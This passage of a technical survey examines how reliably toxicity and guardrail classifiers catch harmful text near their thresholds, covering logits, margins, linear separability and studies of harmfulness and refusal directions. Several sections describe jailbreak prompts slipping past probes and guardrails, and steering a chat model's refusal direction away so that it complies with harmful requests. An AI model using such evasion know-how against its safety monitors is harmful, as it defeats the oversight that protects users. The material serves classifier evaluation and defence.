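# Certifying how reliably toxicity classifiers catch harmful text near the decision boundary

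## Scores, thresholds and margins in a toxicity classifier

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores text for hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful content. The people who run it choose a threshold, and the software flags every text whose score passes it. Many texts score far from the threshold, but the difficult ones score close to it, where a small change in the wording or the threshold can turn a flagged text into an unflagged one. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it is possible to prove that a classifier catches a whole range of harmful texts, including texts nobody has written yet. They trained three classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

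Perspective API, which the Google subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017, was the standard toxicity classifier for most of the past decade. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 241 papers that use or study it and sorted 223 of them by purpose. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, 50 used it to measure the tone of online discussion, 29 used it to filter toxic text out of language models' training data, and 61 used it to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring their output. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement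 and Transition Period*.

A newer use is screening a chatbot's traffic. A guardrail classifier, as *GLiGuard* (2026) uses the term, checks the user's prompt before the language model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. Some guardrails are language models that write a verdict in words, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. Others attach a small scoring formula to a network and produce a score instead of text. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained both kinds on the same data, and the scoring kind matched the accuracy of a reasoning guardrail three times its size with about a hundredth of the computation. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) distinguishes standalone classifiers, which can reject a prompt before the chatbot processes it, from probes, which apply the formula to the chatbot's own internal vectors and so work only with that chatbot. The three classifiers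 of Kezins and colleagues are standalone and of the scoring kind, which matters for proof because a short formula can be analysed mathematically.

### From a text to a score

A tokenizer first splits a comment into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The backbone, a transformer network, then gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors layer by layer, mixing into each one information from other tokens. The classifier uses only one of the vectors from the last layer as the text's representation.

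Which token's vector the classifier uses depends on the direction in which information flows through the model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder, so each token draws on all the others. Its tokenizer puts a special classification token at the front of every text, and that token's final vector represents the whole text. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) gives the length of that vector as 768 numbers. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B are decoders. They predict the next word, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, and only the last token draws on the whole comment. Kezins and colleagues therefore use the first token's vector in BERT and the last token's vector in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

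A single vector can hold only limited information about a long text. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that BERT's first token has to carry everything needed for classification, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful information that this vector lacks. Information the backbone leaves out of the representation cannot affect the score, so two comments with the same representation get the same score even if their words are very different.

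The last part of the classifier is the head. It multiplies each coordinate of the representation x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b:

z = w·x + b

The result z is the logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, and that is the score:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Suppose a toy head uses two coordinates instead of 768, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. If a comment P has the representation (2, 1), then z = 3·2 + 4·1 − 5 = 5, and the score is 0.993.

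The sigmoid increases with z, so sorting texts by score or by logit gives the same order. It also flattens towards both ends. A step in score from 0.45 to 0.55 is a step of 0.4 in logits, while a step from 0.89 to 0.99 is one of 2.5. Score differences are therefore a poor guide to how far apart the head places two texts, and logit differences are usually better.

A score of 0.9 usually does not mean a 90% chance that the text is harmful. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's score does not correspond to how common harm is, how severe it is, or how far annotators agree. Jigsaw normalised the score against a collection of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections. For the same reason, a score of 0.8 can mean different things from different classifiers.

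### Choosing the threshold

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, so choosing a threshold means balancing missed harmful texts against false alarms.

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and it depends heavily on the proportion of harmful texts in the sample. For example, a classifier with a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 6% flags 86 harmful texts and 6 harmless ones in a test set with 100 of each, for a precision of 93%. If both rates stay the same on 10,000 forum comments, of which 1% are harmful, the same classifier flags 86 of the 100 harmful comments and 594 of the 9,900 harmless ones, and its precision falls to 13%.

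The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises a classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5.

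Kezins and colleagues use two thresholds for each classifier. Their "optimal" threshold maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. "Optimal" is a slight overstatement, because J gives a percentage point of missed harm the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, and few operators would weigh them that way. Their "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score that any harmful text in the evaluation set received. Recall on that set is therefore 100% by construction, provided a text that scores exactly the threshold counts as flagged. The pessimistic threshold depends on a single text, the lowest-scoring one out of a hundred. Adding more harmful texts to the evaluation set could lower it but never raise it.

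According to Na, operators of real systems tend to fix a small false-positive rate that their users will tolerate and then measure how much recall is left. This works only if the scores are spread out enough around the threshold. Na found that a reasoning guardrail lost far more recall than a plain encoder at a strict false-positive rate, because the guardrail's scores were clustered near 0 and 1, with little resolution in between.

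A threshold is also specific to one version of one model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

### The threshold as a flat boundary

A text gets flagged when σ(z) > τ, where τ is the threshold. Because the sigmoid only rises, one can undo it on both sides and write the same condition in logits:

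w·x + b > ln(τ / (1 − τ))

The decision boundary consists of the representations for which the two sides of this inequality are equal. In the toy example, with τ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 and the boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. With three coordinates the boundary would be a plane, and with 768 it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. Harmful texts should lie on one side of the boundary and harmless texts on the other.

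The direction of the hyperplane depends on w alone. The threshold changes only the constant on the right side of the equation, so a new threshold shifts the hyperplane parallel to itself. Raising τ to 0.80 in the toy example turns the line into 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 6.39, which lies 0.28 further out on the harmful side. Lowering τ to 0.13 gives 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3.10, a shift of 0.38 the other way. If harmful and harmless texts are mixed together along the direction of w, no threshold will separate them. Separating them requires new weights or a backbone that maps the texts to different points.

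For their BERT classifier, Kezins and colleagues found an optimal threshold of 0.48 and a pessimistic one of 0.13, or −0.08 and −1.90 in logits. Switching from the optimal to the pessimistic threshold lowers the score needed to flag any text, even a harmless one, by 1.82 logits. For GPT-2 the thresholds are 0.37 and 0.15, or −0.53 and −1.73 in logits. For Llama both are 0.80, or 1.39 in logits. Each classifier head has its own scale, so the higher thresholds don't mean that the Llama classifier is the strictest of the three.

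### Three ways to measure a margin

The margin of a text is its distance from the decision boundary, and there are three sensible units for it. They can disagree badly.

In logits, the margin is z − ln(τ / (1 − τ)), which is positive for a flagged text and negative for an unflagged one. A text that the BERT classifier scores at 0.60 has a logit of 0.41, so its margin is 0.49 at the optimal threshold and 2.31 at the pessimistic one.

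In representation space, the margin is the shortest distance from the text's representation to the hyperplane. Moving a distance t directly against w lowers the logit by t times |w|, the length of w, so the margin in representation space is the logit margin divided by |w|. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the smallest distance between an input and the decision boundary the "maximal safe radius". Computing it for a linear head alone takes one division, but they note that it is intractable for a whole neural network.

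In text, the margin is the smallest number of edits that changes the decision, using only edits from an agreed list, such as swapping a word for a synonym or introducing a typo. If the aim is to catch harmful text, the edits should also keep the text harmful. No formula gives this margin. Each edited version has to go through the tokenizer and the backbone to get a score, and the number of versions grows quickly. A comment of twenty words with ten substitutes for each word has 1.14 million versions that differ from it in exactly three places.

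In the toy head, a text's score and logit margin can change while its distance from the boundary stays the same. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so comment P, at (2, 1) with a logit of 5, has a logit margin of 5 at τ = 0.5 and lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Dividing the weights and bias by ten gives w = (0.3, 0.4) and b = −0.5. The boundary at τ = 0.5 and the decision for every text stay the same. P is still at a distance of 1, but its logit margin falls to 0.5 and its score falls from 0.993 to 0.62.

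Next suppose that swapping one word in P moves its representation to (0.8, 0.1). The logit under the original head becomes 3·0.8 + 4·0.1 − 5 = −2.2, so the classifier misses the comment after a single edit, even though P originally scored 0.993. A second comment, Q, at (1.1, 0.5), has a logit of only 0.3 and is 0.06 from the boundary. But if Q's meaning is spread over many words and no single edit moves its representation by more than 0.025, it takes at least three edits to move Q across the boundary.

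| Comment and head | Score | Margin in logits | Distance from boundary | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, original head | 0.993 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| P, head divided by ten | 0.62 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Q, original head | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 3 or more |

Logit margins from two classifiers can't be compared without knowing the length of each classifier's weight vector w. Distances have a similar problem, because a distance of 1 is large if all the harmful texts lie within 0.1 of each other but trivial if they are spread over 100. Neither the margin nor the distance limits how many edits a writer needs to move a text across the threshold, because that depends on how far the backbone moves a representation when a word changes, which isn't part of the head's formula.

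### The three classifiers and their test results

Kezins and colleagues trained their classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) assembled at Nvidia and described in *Aegis2.0*. Its 34,248 samples of people's exchanges with language models consist of 16,880 prompts alone and 17,368 prompts with a response. They cover twelve main kinds of risk, including hate, violence, weapons, drugs, suicide and privacy, and nine finer ones such as fraud and malware. Twelve annotators labelled the data, with at least three labels per sample, and agreed about 74% of the time. They could also mark a doubtful case as "Needs Caution", and whoever trains a classifier on the data has to decide whether to treat such cases as safe or unsafe. Where the annotators had judged an exchange unsafe, three language models voted on whether the response was harmful too, since it might have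 been a refusal. The annotators presumably disagreed most about borderline texts, so a classifier trained on this data has the least consistent labels near its decision boundary.

Kezins and colleagues started each backbone from its published weights. They adjusted every weight in BERT and GPT-2, making two passes through the data for BERT and one for GPT-2, with a learning rate fifty times as high for the head as for the backbone. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They trained all three models with binary cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low scores on harmful texts and high scores on harmless ones. The whole project took about four hours of GPU time, so these are modest classifiers rather than commercial products.

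Kezins and colleagues tested their classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups written by the language model GPT-3. Half the statements were meant to be toxic and half benign. To get a toxic statement, Hartvigsen and colleagues gave GPT-3 a list of toxic sentences about a group and let it continue. About 98% of the statements contain no slur or swearword, which makes them hard to detect. Two existing classifiers scored an AUC of just 0.57 on a human-checked portion, then 0.96 and 0.93 after Hartvigsen and colleagues trained them on the new data. Kezins and colleagues thus trained their classifiers on a broad mixture of chatbot misuse but tested them on one narrow kind of harmful text, bigotry expressed mostly without slurs or swearwords.

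ToxiGen labels a statement toxic if the sentences used to prompt GPT-3 were toxic, even if the statement itself is not. Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate 250 of the statements. With ordinary generation, the raters judged 42 of 62 statements from toxic prompts to be toxic. A second method, which produced about 5% of the dataset, steered GPT-3 towards text that an existing classifier would label non-toxic. With that method, the raters judged 25 of 62 statements from toxic prompts to be toxic. In a larger sample, all three raters agreed on 55% of the statements.

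It is hard to tell how much of this carries over to the evaluation set. Kezins and colleagues treat a record as an exchange, with the prompting list as the user's message and GPT-3's continuation as the response. In one of the two records they print, the message is a string of sexist remarks and the response is a harmless ramble about local news articles. A reader would call the whole exchange harmful, but not the response alone. The Llama classifier's near-perfect result suggests that it responded largely to the prompting lists, because a classifier given only the continuations could hardly agree so well with labels that human raters disputed in a third of the toxic cases. This is an inference, though, and a few mislabelled texts may remain. They would matter most for the pessimistic threshold, because a single mislabelled text can lower it.

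Kezins and colleagues report precision and recall on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, which is enough to calculate the number of false positives. At its optimal threshold, BERT flags 86 harmful texts with a precision of 0.9348, so it flags 86 / 0.9348 ≈ 92 texts in total, of which 6 are harmless.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal threshold (logit) | 0.48 (−0.08) | 0.37 (−0.53) | 0.80 (1.39) |
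| Recall there | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| False positives there, of 100 | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Pessimistic threshold (logit) | 0.13 (−1.90) | 0.15 (−1.73) | 0.80 (1.39) |
| Recall there | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives there, of 100 | 59 | 83 | 3 |

BERT and GPT-2 have almost the same recall at their optimal thresholds, but GPT-2 raises four times as many false alarms. GPT-2 also has a lower AUC. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless text from this set, GPT-2 gives the harmless text the higher toxicity score in roughly 1,770, BERT in 440 and Llama in 63.

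Many texts score between the two thresholds. For BERT, 14 harmful and 53 harmless texts, a third of the evaluation set, score between 0.13 and 0.48, a band 1.82 logits wide. For GPT-2, 15 harmful and 58 harmless texts fall in a band 1.20 logits wide. Catching these last 14 or 15 harmful texts means flagging more than half of all harmless texts with BERT and more than four fifths with GPT-2. No operator could run a comment section that way, so even if BERT does well at its pessimistic threshold, it would be nearly useless in service at that setting. Llama has no such band because the score of its lowest-scoring harmful text is also the threshold that gives the best J.

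These figures are somewhat too favorable to the classifiers, because Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same 200 texts used to measure recall and false positives. Results on new texts would probably be slightly worse.

All of this is testing, which means collecting examples, running them through the classifier and counting the errors. The count describes those 200 exchanges and, with some statistics, provides evidence about others drawn in the same way. It cannot rule out an untested harmful text that scores 0.01. Certification starts from a defined set of inputs instead of a sample. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe formal verification as an attempt to prove that every input satisfying one condition yields an output satisfying another. The attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample or no answer. The set might contain every version of one comment with up to two words swapped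 or, as in Kezins and colleagues' work, every point inside a shape drawn around the representations of known harmful texts. Such a shape contains infinitely many points, so they can't be tested one by one, but a short calculation covers them all for a head as simple as w·x + b. Kezins and colleagues also calculate a weaker guarantee, the share of a modelled distribution of harmful text that scores above the threshold. Both guarantees apply only to the set or distribution as defined, and neither shows whether real harmful texts fall inside it.

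## How language models represent harmful and harmless text

A linear head can classify every text correctly only if the backbone maps harmful and harmless texts to opposite sides of some hyperplane. Two sets of representations that can be divided this way are linearly separable, meaning there are weights w and a constant b for which w·x + b is positive whenever x represents a harmful text and negative whenever x represents a harmless one.

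In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested for linear separability with a support vector machine, which looks for the hyperplane with the widest gap on either side. They set the penalty for a misplaced point so high that the method should produce errors only when no hyperplane can separate the two sets without them. They counted the sets as separable only if there were no errors.

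The test needs plenty of data because, when there are fewer points than dimensions, some hyperplane will almost always separate them correctly, even if the labels are random. Saglam and colleagues left out two subjects with too few texts for this reason. The 200 texts on which Kezins and colleagues tested their classifiers are also too few, since some hyperplane in BERT's 768 dimensions almost certainly separates the harmful ones from the harmless ones. The BERT classifier's AUC on these texts is still below 1 because the classifier learned its weights from other texts, so the AUC is more informative than the separability test.

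Most of the study by Saglam and colleagues concerns scientific abstracts. They ran texts from six fields through 11 decoder models of 124 million to 24 billion parameters and tested all 15 pairs of fields. In each model's best layer, a hyperplane perfectly separates the two fields in all 15 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, 8 pairs for the largest GPT-2 and none for the smallest. The smallest GPT-2 still comes close on every pair, with a hyperplane sorting about 97% of the abstracts correctly.

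### Three arrangements that a hyperplane can separate

Harmful and harmless texts can be separable in very different arrangements. In the simplest, harmful texts cluster around one point and harmless texts around another. The boundary then runs through nearly empty space, so an operator can move the threshold far without changing many decisions. A text near the boundary is unusual and probably unlike most of the training data.

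Harm might instead increase steadily along a single direction, from mild insults to explicit threats. Many texts would then lie near the boundary, and they would be the mild or ambiguous ones on which annotators disagree. Even a small shift in the threshold would therefore change many decisions.

A third possibility is that racist jokes, weapon recipes and encouragement to suicide form separate groups that have little in common except their side of the plane. Each group has its own margin, and a group can lie close to the boundary without being mild, for example because the training data contained little of that kind of harm. Separate groups also make it harder to draw one shape around all the harmful texts. Suppose three groups of equal size lie 1, 2 and 9 units from the boundary. Their average lies 4 units from it, and a ball centred there needs a radius of at least 5 to include the farthest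 group. The ball therefore extends at least 1 unit past the boundary, into a part of the space that may contain no harmful text.

Some evidence suggests that models represent harmfulness along a single direction. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) fitted linear probes for different kinds of harm and compared their weight vectors. In every layer but the second-to-last, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in those vectors. After removing what these probes had used, the study fitted new ones, which also mostly shared one direction, at right angles to the first. But similar weights for different harms do not show that the texts themselves lie along a line, because the texts can differ in thousands of other coordinates that the probes ignore. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that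 the direction from harmless to harmful prompts varies with the category of risk, which fits scattered groups of harmful text better than a single line.

### Direct and disguised prompts

Saglam and colleagues looked for clusters of harmful text in chat models, using about 260,000 prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset. Some prompts are direct requests, and others are adversarial, meaning that they disguise the request with a story or by other means, as jailbreaks do. Both kinds include harmful and benign prompts.

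In the final layer, direct harmful and direct benign prompts formed well-separated clusters, and both lay apart from the adversarial prompts. Harmful and benign adversarial prompts overlapped, so the adversarial cluster mixes the two kinds of text that a classifier has to tell apart. Saglam and colleagues accurately describe distinct clusters of benign, harmful and adversarially framed prompts, but their summary omits this overlap.

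They then trained a probe on the final-layer vectors of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version to sort prompts into the four types. They report an accuracy of 96.7% in their introduction but 94.06% in their results section. The lower figure matches their published counts of 3,960 correct answers out of 4,210. Grouping the four types into harmful and benign gives the following counts.

| Test prompts | Number | Judged harmful | Judged benign |
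|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, benign | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Direct, harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Adversarial, benign | 210 | 55 | 155 |
| Adversarial, harmful | 2,000 | 1,837 | 163 |

All of the probe's errors were on adversarial prompts. It flagged about a quarter of the benign adversarial prompts and missed 8% of the harmful ones. Of the 318 adversarial prompts it classified as benign, more than half were harmful. Because the probe is a six-layer network and not a linear formula, its successes do not establish that a flat boundary would do as well. Since all the prompts come from WildJailbreak, the clusters may partly reflect how that dataset was written.

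### Margins at every layer

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) measured the margins of prompts directly. They used nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and seven safety benchmarks: XSTest, WildJailbreak, JBB-Behaviors, DoNotAnswer, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and ToxicChat. They trained on 70% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

For each prompt, they took the last token's vector h at every layer, before the model began its reply, and calculated three margins from it. A positive value for these margins means safe, the opposite of the sign convention for the logit margins above.

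The centroid margin compares the distances from h to the average unsafe vector and to the average safe vector in the training data:

m_centroid(h) = |h − μ_unsafe| − |h − μ_safe|

It is zero on the hyperplane halfway between the two averages, which is the natural boundary between two compact, round clusters.

The nearest-neighbour margin uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. With D_unsafe(h) as the average distance from h to its eight nearest unsafe training prompts, and D_safe(h) as the same for safe ones:

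m_neighbour(h) = D_unsafe(h) − D_safe(h)

Because this margin depends only on nearby examples, it can follow scattered groups.

The linear margin comes from a boundary fitted to the labels by logistic regression, after rescaling each coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With z as the rescaled h:

m_linear(h) = w·z + b

Each prompt has three profiles, one for each kind of margin, running from the first layer to the last. Geometry-Lite summarises each profile in 13 numbers. Seven describe where the profile lies relative to the boundary, such as its final value, its lowest value and the share of layers on the unsafe side. Two measure movement towards the unsafe side between layers, and four describe the profile's shape. A second logistic regression turns all 39 numbers into a probability that the prompt is unsafe.

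Averaged over the nine models, Geometry-Lite has an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.941 for a probe on the best single layer and 0.933 for one on the final layer. Sim and Park chose BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF in advance as a hard subset because these datasets contain real users' prompts, human labels and preference data. On this subset, Geometry-Lite's AUC falls by about 0.07, to 0.883. Some of that drop may come from disputed labels rather than from the representations.

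| Model | AUC, final layer only | AUC, Geometry-Lite | AUC, Geometry-Lite, hard subset | Recall at 3% false positives, Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.875 | 60% |
| Llama 8B | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.898 | 68% |
| Llama 70B | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.898 | 71% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.933 | 0.954 | 0.878 | 60% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.935 | 0.956 | 0.886 | 67% |
| Gemma 27B | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.888 | 68% |
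| Qwen 1.7B | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.851 | 54% |
| Qwen 8B | 0.933 | 0.956 | 0.882 | 64% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.934 | 0.960 | 0.894 | 67% |

Increasing Llama's size from 1 to 8 billion parameters raises its AUC by 0.013, but going from 8 to 70 billion adds only 0.003.

Reading every layer helps more at a strict threshold than the AUC suggests. At a false-positive rate of 3%, Geometry-Lite catches 64.3% of unsafe prompts on average, against 56.4% for the best single layer. The AUC can hide a difference of this size because it also counts false-positive rates that no operator would accept. The particular 39 numbers matter little, since a simpler method that combines the linear margins from all layers reaches 64.1%. The 21 numbers that describe position relative to the boundary account for nearly all of the performance, with an AUC of 0.954 by themselves.

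Sim and Park also tried each kind of margin separately. The linear margins reached an AUC of 0.950, the nearest-neighbour margins 0.942 and the centroid margins 0.883. The centroid margins did clearly worse than a fitted boundary, so the safe and unsafe prompts in this mixture of benchmarks are not simply two compact, round clusters of similar size. If they were, the centroid margins should do about as well as the fitted boundary.

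### Fitted boundaries and unseen benchmarks

The methods rank differently on unfamiliar data. Sim and Park tested on each of the seven benchmarks after training on the other six. When the unseen benchmark was one of the three hard ones, the centroid margins had the highest AUC (0.837), followed by the linear margins (0.825), the full Geometry-Lite (0.821) and the nearest-neighbour margins (0.789). At a false-positive rate of 5%, the centroid margins caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts and Geometry-Lite caught 29.1%.

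They also measured the distance between the average safe and unsafe margins, relative to the spread within each class. For the fitted linear boundary, this separation was 2.80 on the six training benchmarks and 0.85 on the unseen hard one. For the centroid margin, it was 1.05 on the training benchmarks and 0.96 on the hard one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates. The first tracks harm, averaging 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The second tracks a habit of phrasing that happens to be more common in the harmful training prompts. It averages 0.2 for harmful prompts and −0.2 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

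The direction between the class means is (2, 0.4), which depends almost entirely on the harm coordinate. The best fitted boundary weights each coordinate by its difference in class means divided by its variance. This gives weights of (2, 40), so the boundary depends mostly on phrasing. On the training data, the classes lie 4.5 standard deviations apart along the fitted direction and 2.1 along the class-mean direction. On a new benchmark where phrasing is unrelated to harm, the separation drops to 0.9 standard deviations along the fitted direction but only to 2.0 along the class-mean direction.

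Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested which features simpler probes had picked up, which Sim and Park did not do for their boundaries. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, using the last layer's vector for the last token. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. But a probe on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that scored 99.5% on such prompts caught only 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests not used to train it.

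Next they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The same kind of probe, trained with AdvBench, classified only 21% of these harmless versions correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, keeping them harmless, the probe classified 96% correctly. Probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe XSTest prompts, which use alarming words innocently, as in killing a Python process.

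Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. This is convincing for their probes, but it is weaker evidence about what the backbones represent. When all the malicious prompts come from one source and all the benign ones from another, a probe can separate them by style as well as by harm. The problem is common in this kind of data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 17 datasets for its tests on unseen datasets, of which six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. When trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, Geometry-Lite still had an average AUC of 0.898.

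The heads that Kezins and colleagues trained are also fitted boundaries, so in principle they share this weakness. But their training data, AEGIS 2.0, contains both safe and unsafe exchanges, so a text's source reveals less about whether it is safe. The test texts come from ToxiGen, so the classifiers' AUCs already measure performance on an unfamiliar dataset, though only one.

### Harmfulness and refusal

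A chat model that has learned to refuse harmful requests represents both whether a prompt is harmful and whether it is about to refuse, and the two signals are easy to confuse. *HARC* (2026) describes how researchers extract both by taking the difference between the model's average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. This difference gives a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the instruction and introduce the reply. Adding the refusal direction to the vectors of a harmless prompt makes the model refuse it, and removing the direction makes the model comply with harmful requests.

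Zhao and colleagues separated the signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal by examining harmful prompts that three chat models had accepted and harmless prompts that they had refused. At the last instruction token, the models' representations of the accepted harmful prompts were mostly closer to those of other harmful prompts. At the last template token, they were closer to those of other accepted prompts. The refused harmless prompts were closer to other harmless prompts at the instruction token and to other refused prompts at the template token.

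The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. This is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. Zhao and colleagues got stronger evidence from a steering experiment, in which they asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". When they pushed the vectors of a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction, the answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly". When they pushed along the refusal direction, it generally stayed "No". If the refusal direction had represented harm, both pushes should have had the same effect.

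Later work found a similar split in other models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) located a multilingual model's harm signal in the middle layers, where the average harmful and harmless prompts were up to 0.95 standard deviations apart. The change that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm signal throughout. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that in four chat models, the vectors at the token just before the reply vary in only 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B the figure was about 10, compared with more than 35 at tokens within the text.

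The choice of token therefore matters for a classifier that reads one vector. A chat model refuses most harmful prompts in ordinary training data, so a head that reads the last template token can fit the labels well by learning refusal. It would then miss successful jailbreaks, which are harmful prompts the model accepts, and flag harmless prompts the model wrongly refuses. Sim and Park's refusal probe had an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.933 for the final-layer probe. However, the gap may have another cause, because the refusal probe used class means and the final-layer probe used a fitted boundary.

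Reading the harmfulness signal helps detect harmful prompts, but not reliably. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares a prompt's vectors at the last instruction token with the average vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. On prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 by persuasion, it caught 75%, while Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guardrail model, caught 18%. On those that had used elaborate templates, the detector caught 54% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. Some persuasive prompts moved the harmfulness signal to the harmless side, and a classifier head that reads only this signal can't catch them.

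The classifiers of Kezins and colleagues are probably less affected by the confusion between harm and refusal. BERT and GPT-2 never learned to refuse, and the name Llama-3.1-8B normally refers to the version without chat training. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found only a weak precursor of the refusal direction before chat training, with a cosine of 0.155 to the later direction. Kezins and colleagues also trained their backbones along with the heads, which can move information about harm into the vector that the head takes as input. The studies of chat models kept the backbone fixed, so their geometric findings apply only loosely to the three trained classifiers. How tightly harmful text clusters in those classifiers has to be measured separately.

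### Average separation and the boundary

A classifier can have a high AUC or accuracy even when many harmful texts lie near its boundary, because easy cases can dominate both averages. The four-way probe of Saglam and colleagues made no errors on direct prompts and classified 88.7% of adversarial ones correctly. On a test set with nine direct prompts for every adversarial one, its accuracy would be 98.9%.

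To test performance near the decision boundary, Sim and Park took, for each model, the 30% of test prompts that the best single-layer probe scored closest to 0.5. On these prompts, the probe's average AUC was 0.758 and Geometry-Lite's was 0.826. This selection puts the single-layer probe at a disadvantage because it picks the prompts that probe was least certain about, but Geometry-Lite also fell well below its overall AUC of 0.955. At a false-positive rate of 3%, Geometry-Lite caught only 24% of the unsafe prompts in this subset. Results were not reliably better with bigger models. Geometry-Lite's AUC was 0.810 with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.807 with the 27-billion-parameter one.

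Classifiers with the same AUC can also distribute their errors differently. If nine tenths of harmful texts score above every harmless text and the remaining tenth are placed at random among the harmless ones, the AUC is 0.95, and recall at a false-positive rate of 3% is about 90%. Geometry-Lite has almost the same AUC but a recall of 64%. The scores of its safe and unsafe prompts evidently overlap over a broad range, not just for a small group of prompts that it cannot separate.

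The pessimistic threshold depends even less on the average. Suppose 99 of 100 harmful texts score above all 100 harmless texts, and the remaining one scores below every harmless text. The AUC is 0.99, higher than that of Kezins and colleagues' BERT classifier, but the pessimistic threshold flags every harmless text.

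## Why the margin around harmful text can be thin

For their BERT classifier, Kezins and colleagues estimate that practically all harmful text scores above the pessimistic threshold of 0.13, but only 55% scores above the optimal threshold of 0.48, so nearly half would fall between the two. They describe BERT's safety margin as sparsely populated but did not test why. Possible causes include training labels that people disagree about, test texts unlike the training texts, too little training, and the effect of random noise on vectors with many coordinates. Several of these could act together. Overconfidence is a related problem, because a high score can make a thin margin look wide.

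### Labels that people disagree about

A comment may imply an insult, quote a slur to condemn it, or use a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Annotators often disagree about such comments. Their wording can be almost the same as a plainly harmful or plainly harmless comment's, so the backbone may represent the two comments in nearly the same way.

Training then pulls the score towards the middle. Suppose that a share p of the training texts around one point in representation space carry the label "harmful". If the classifier gives them all the score s, their average cross-entropy loss is

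−p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

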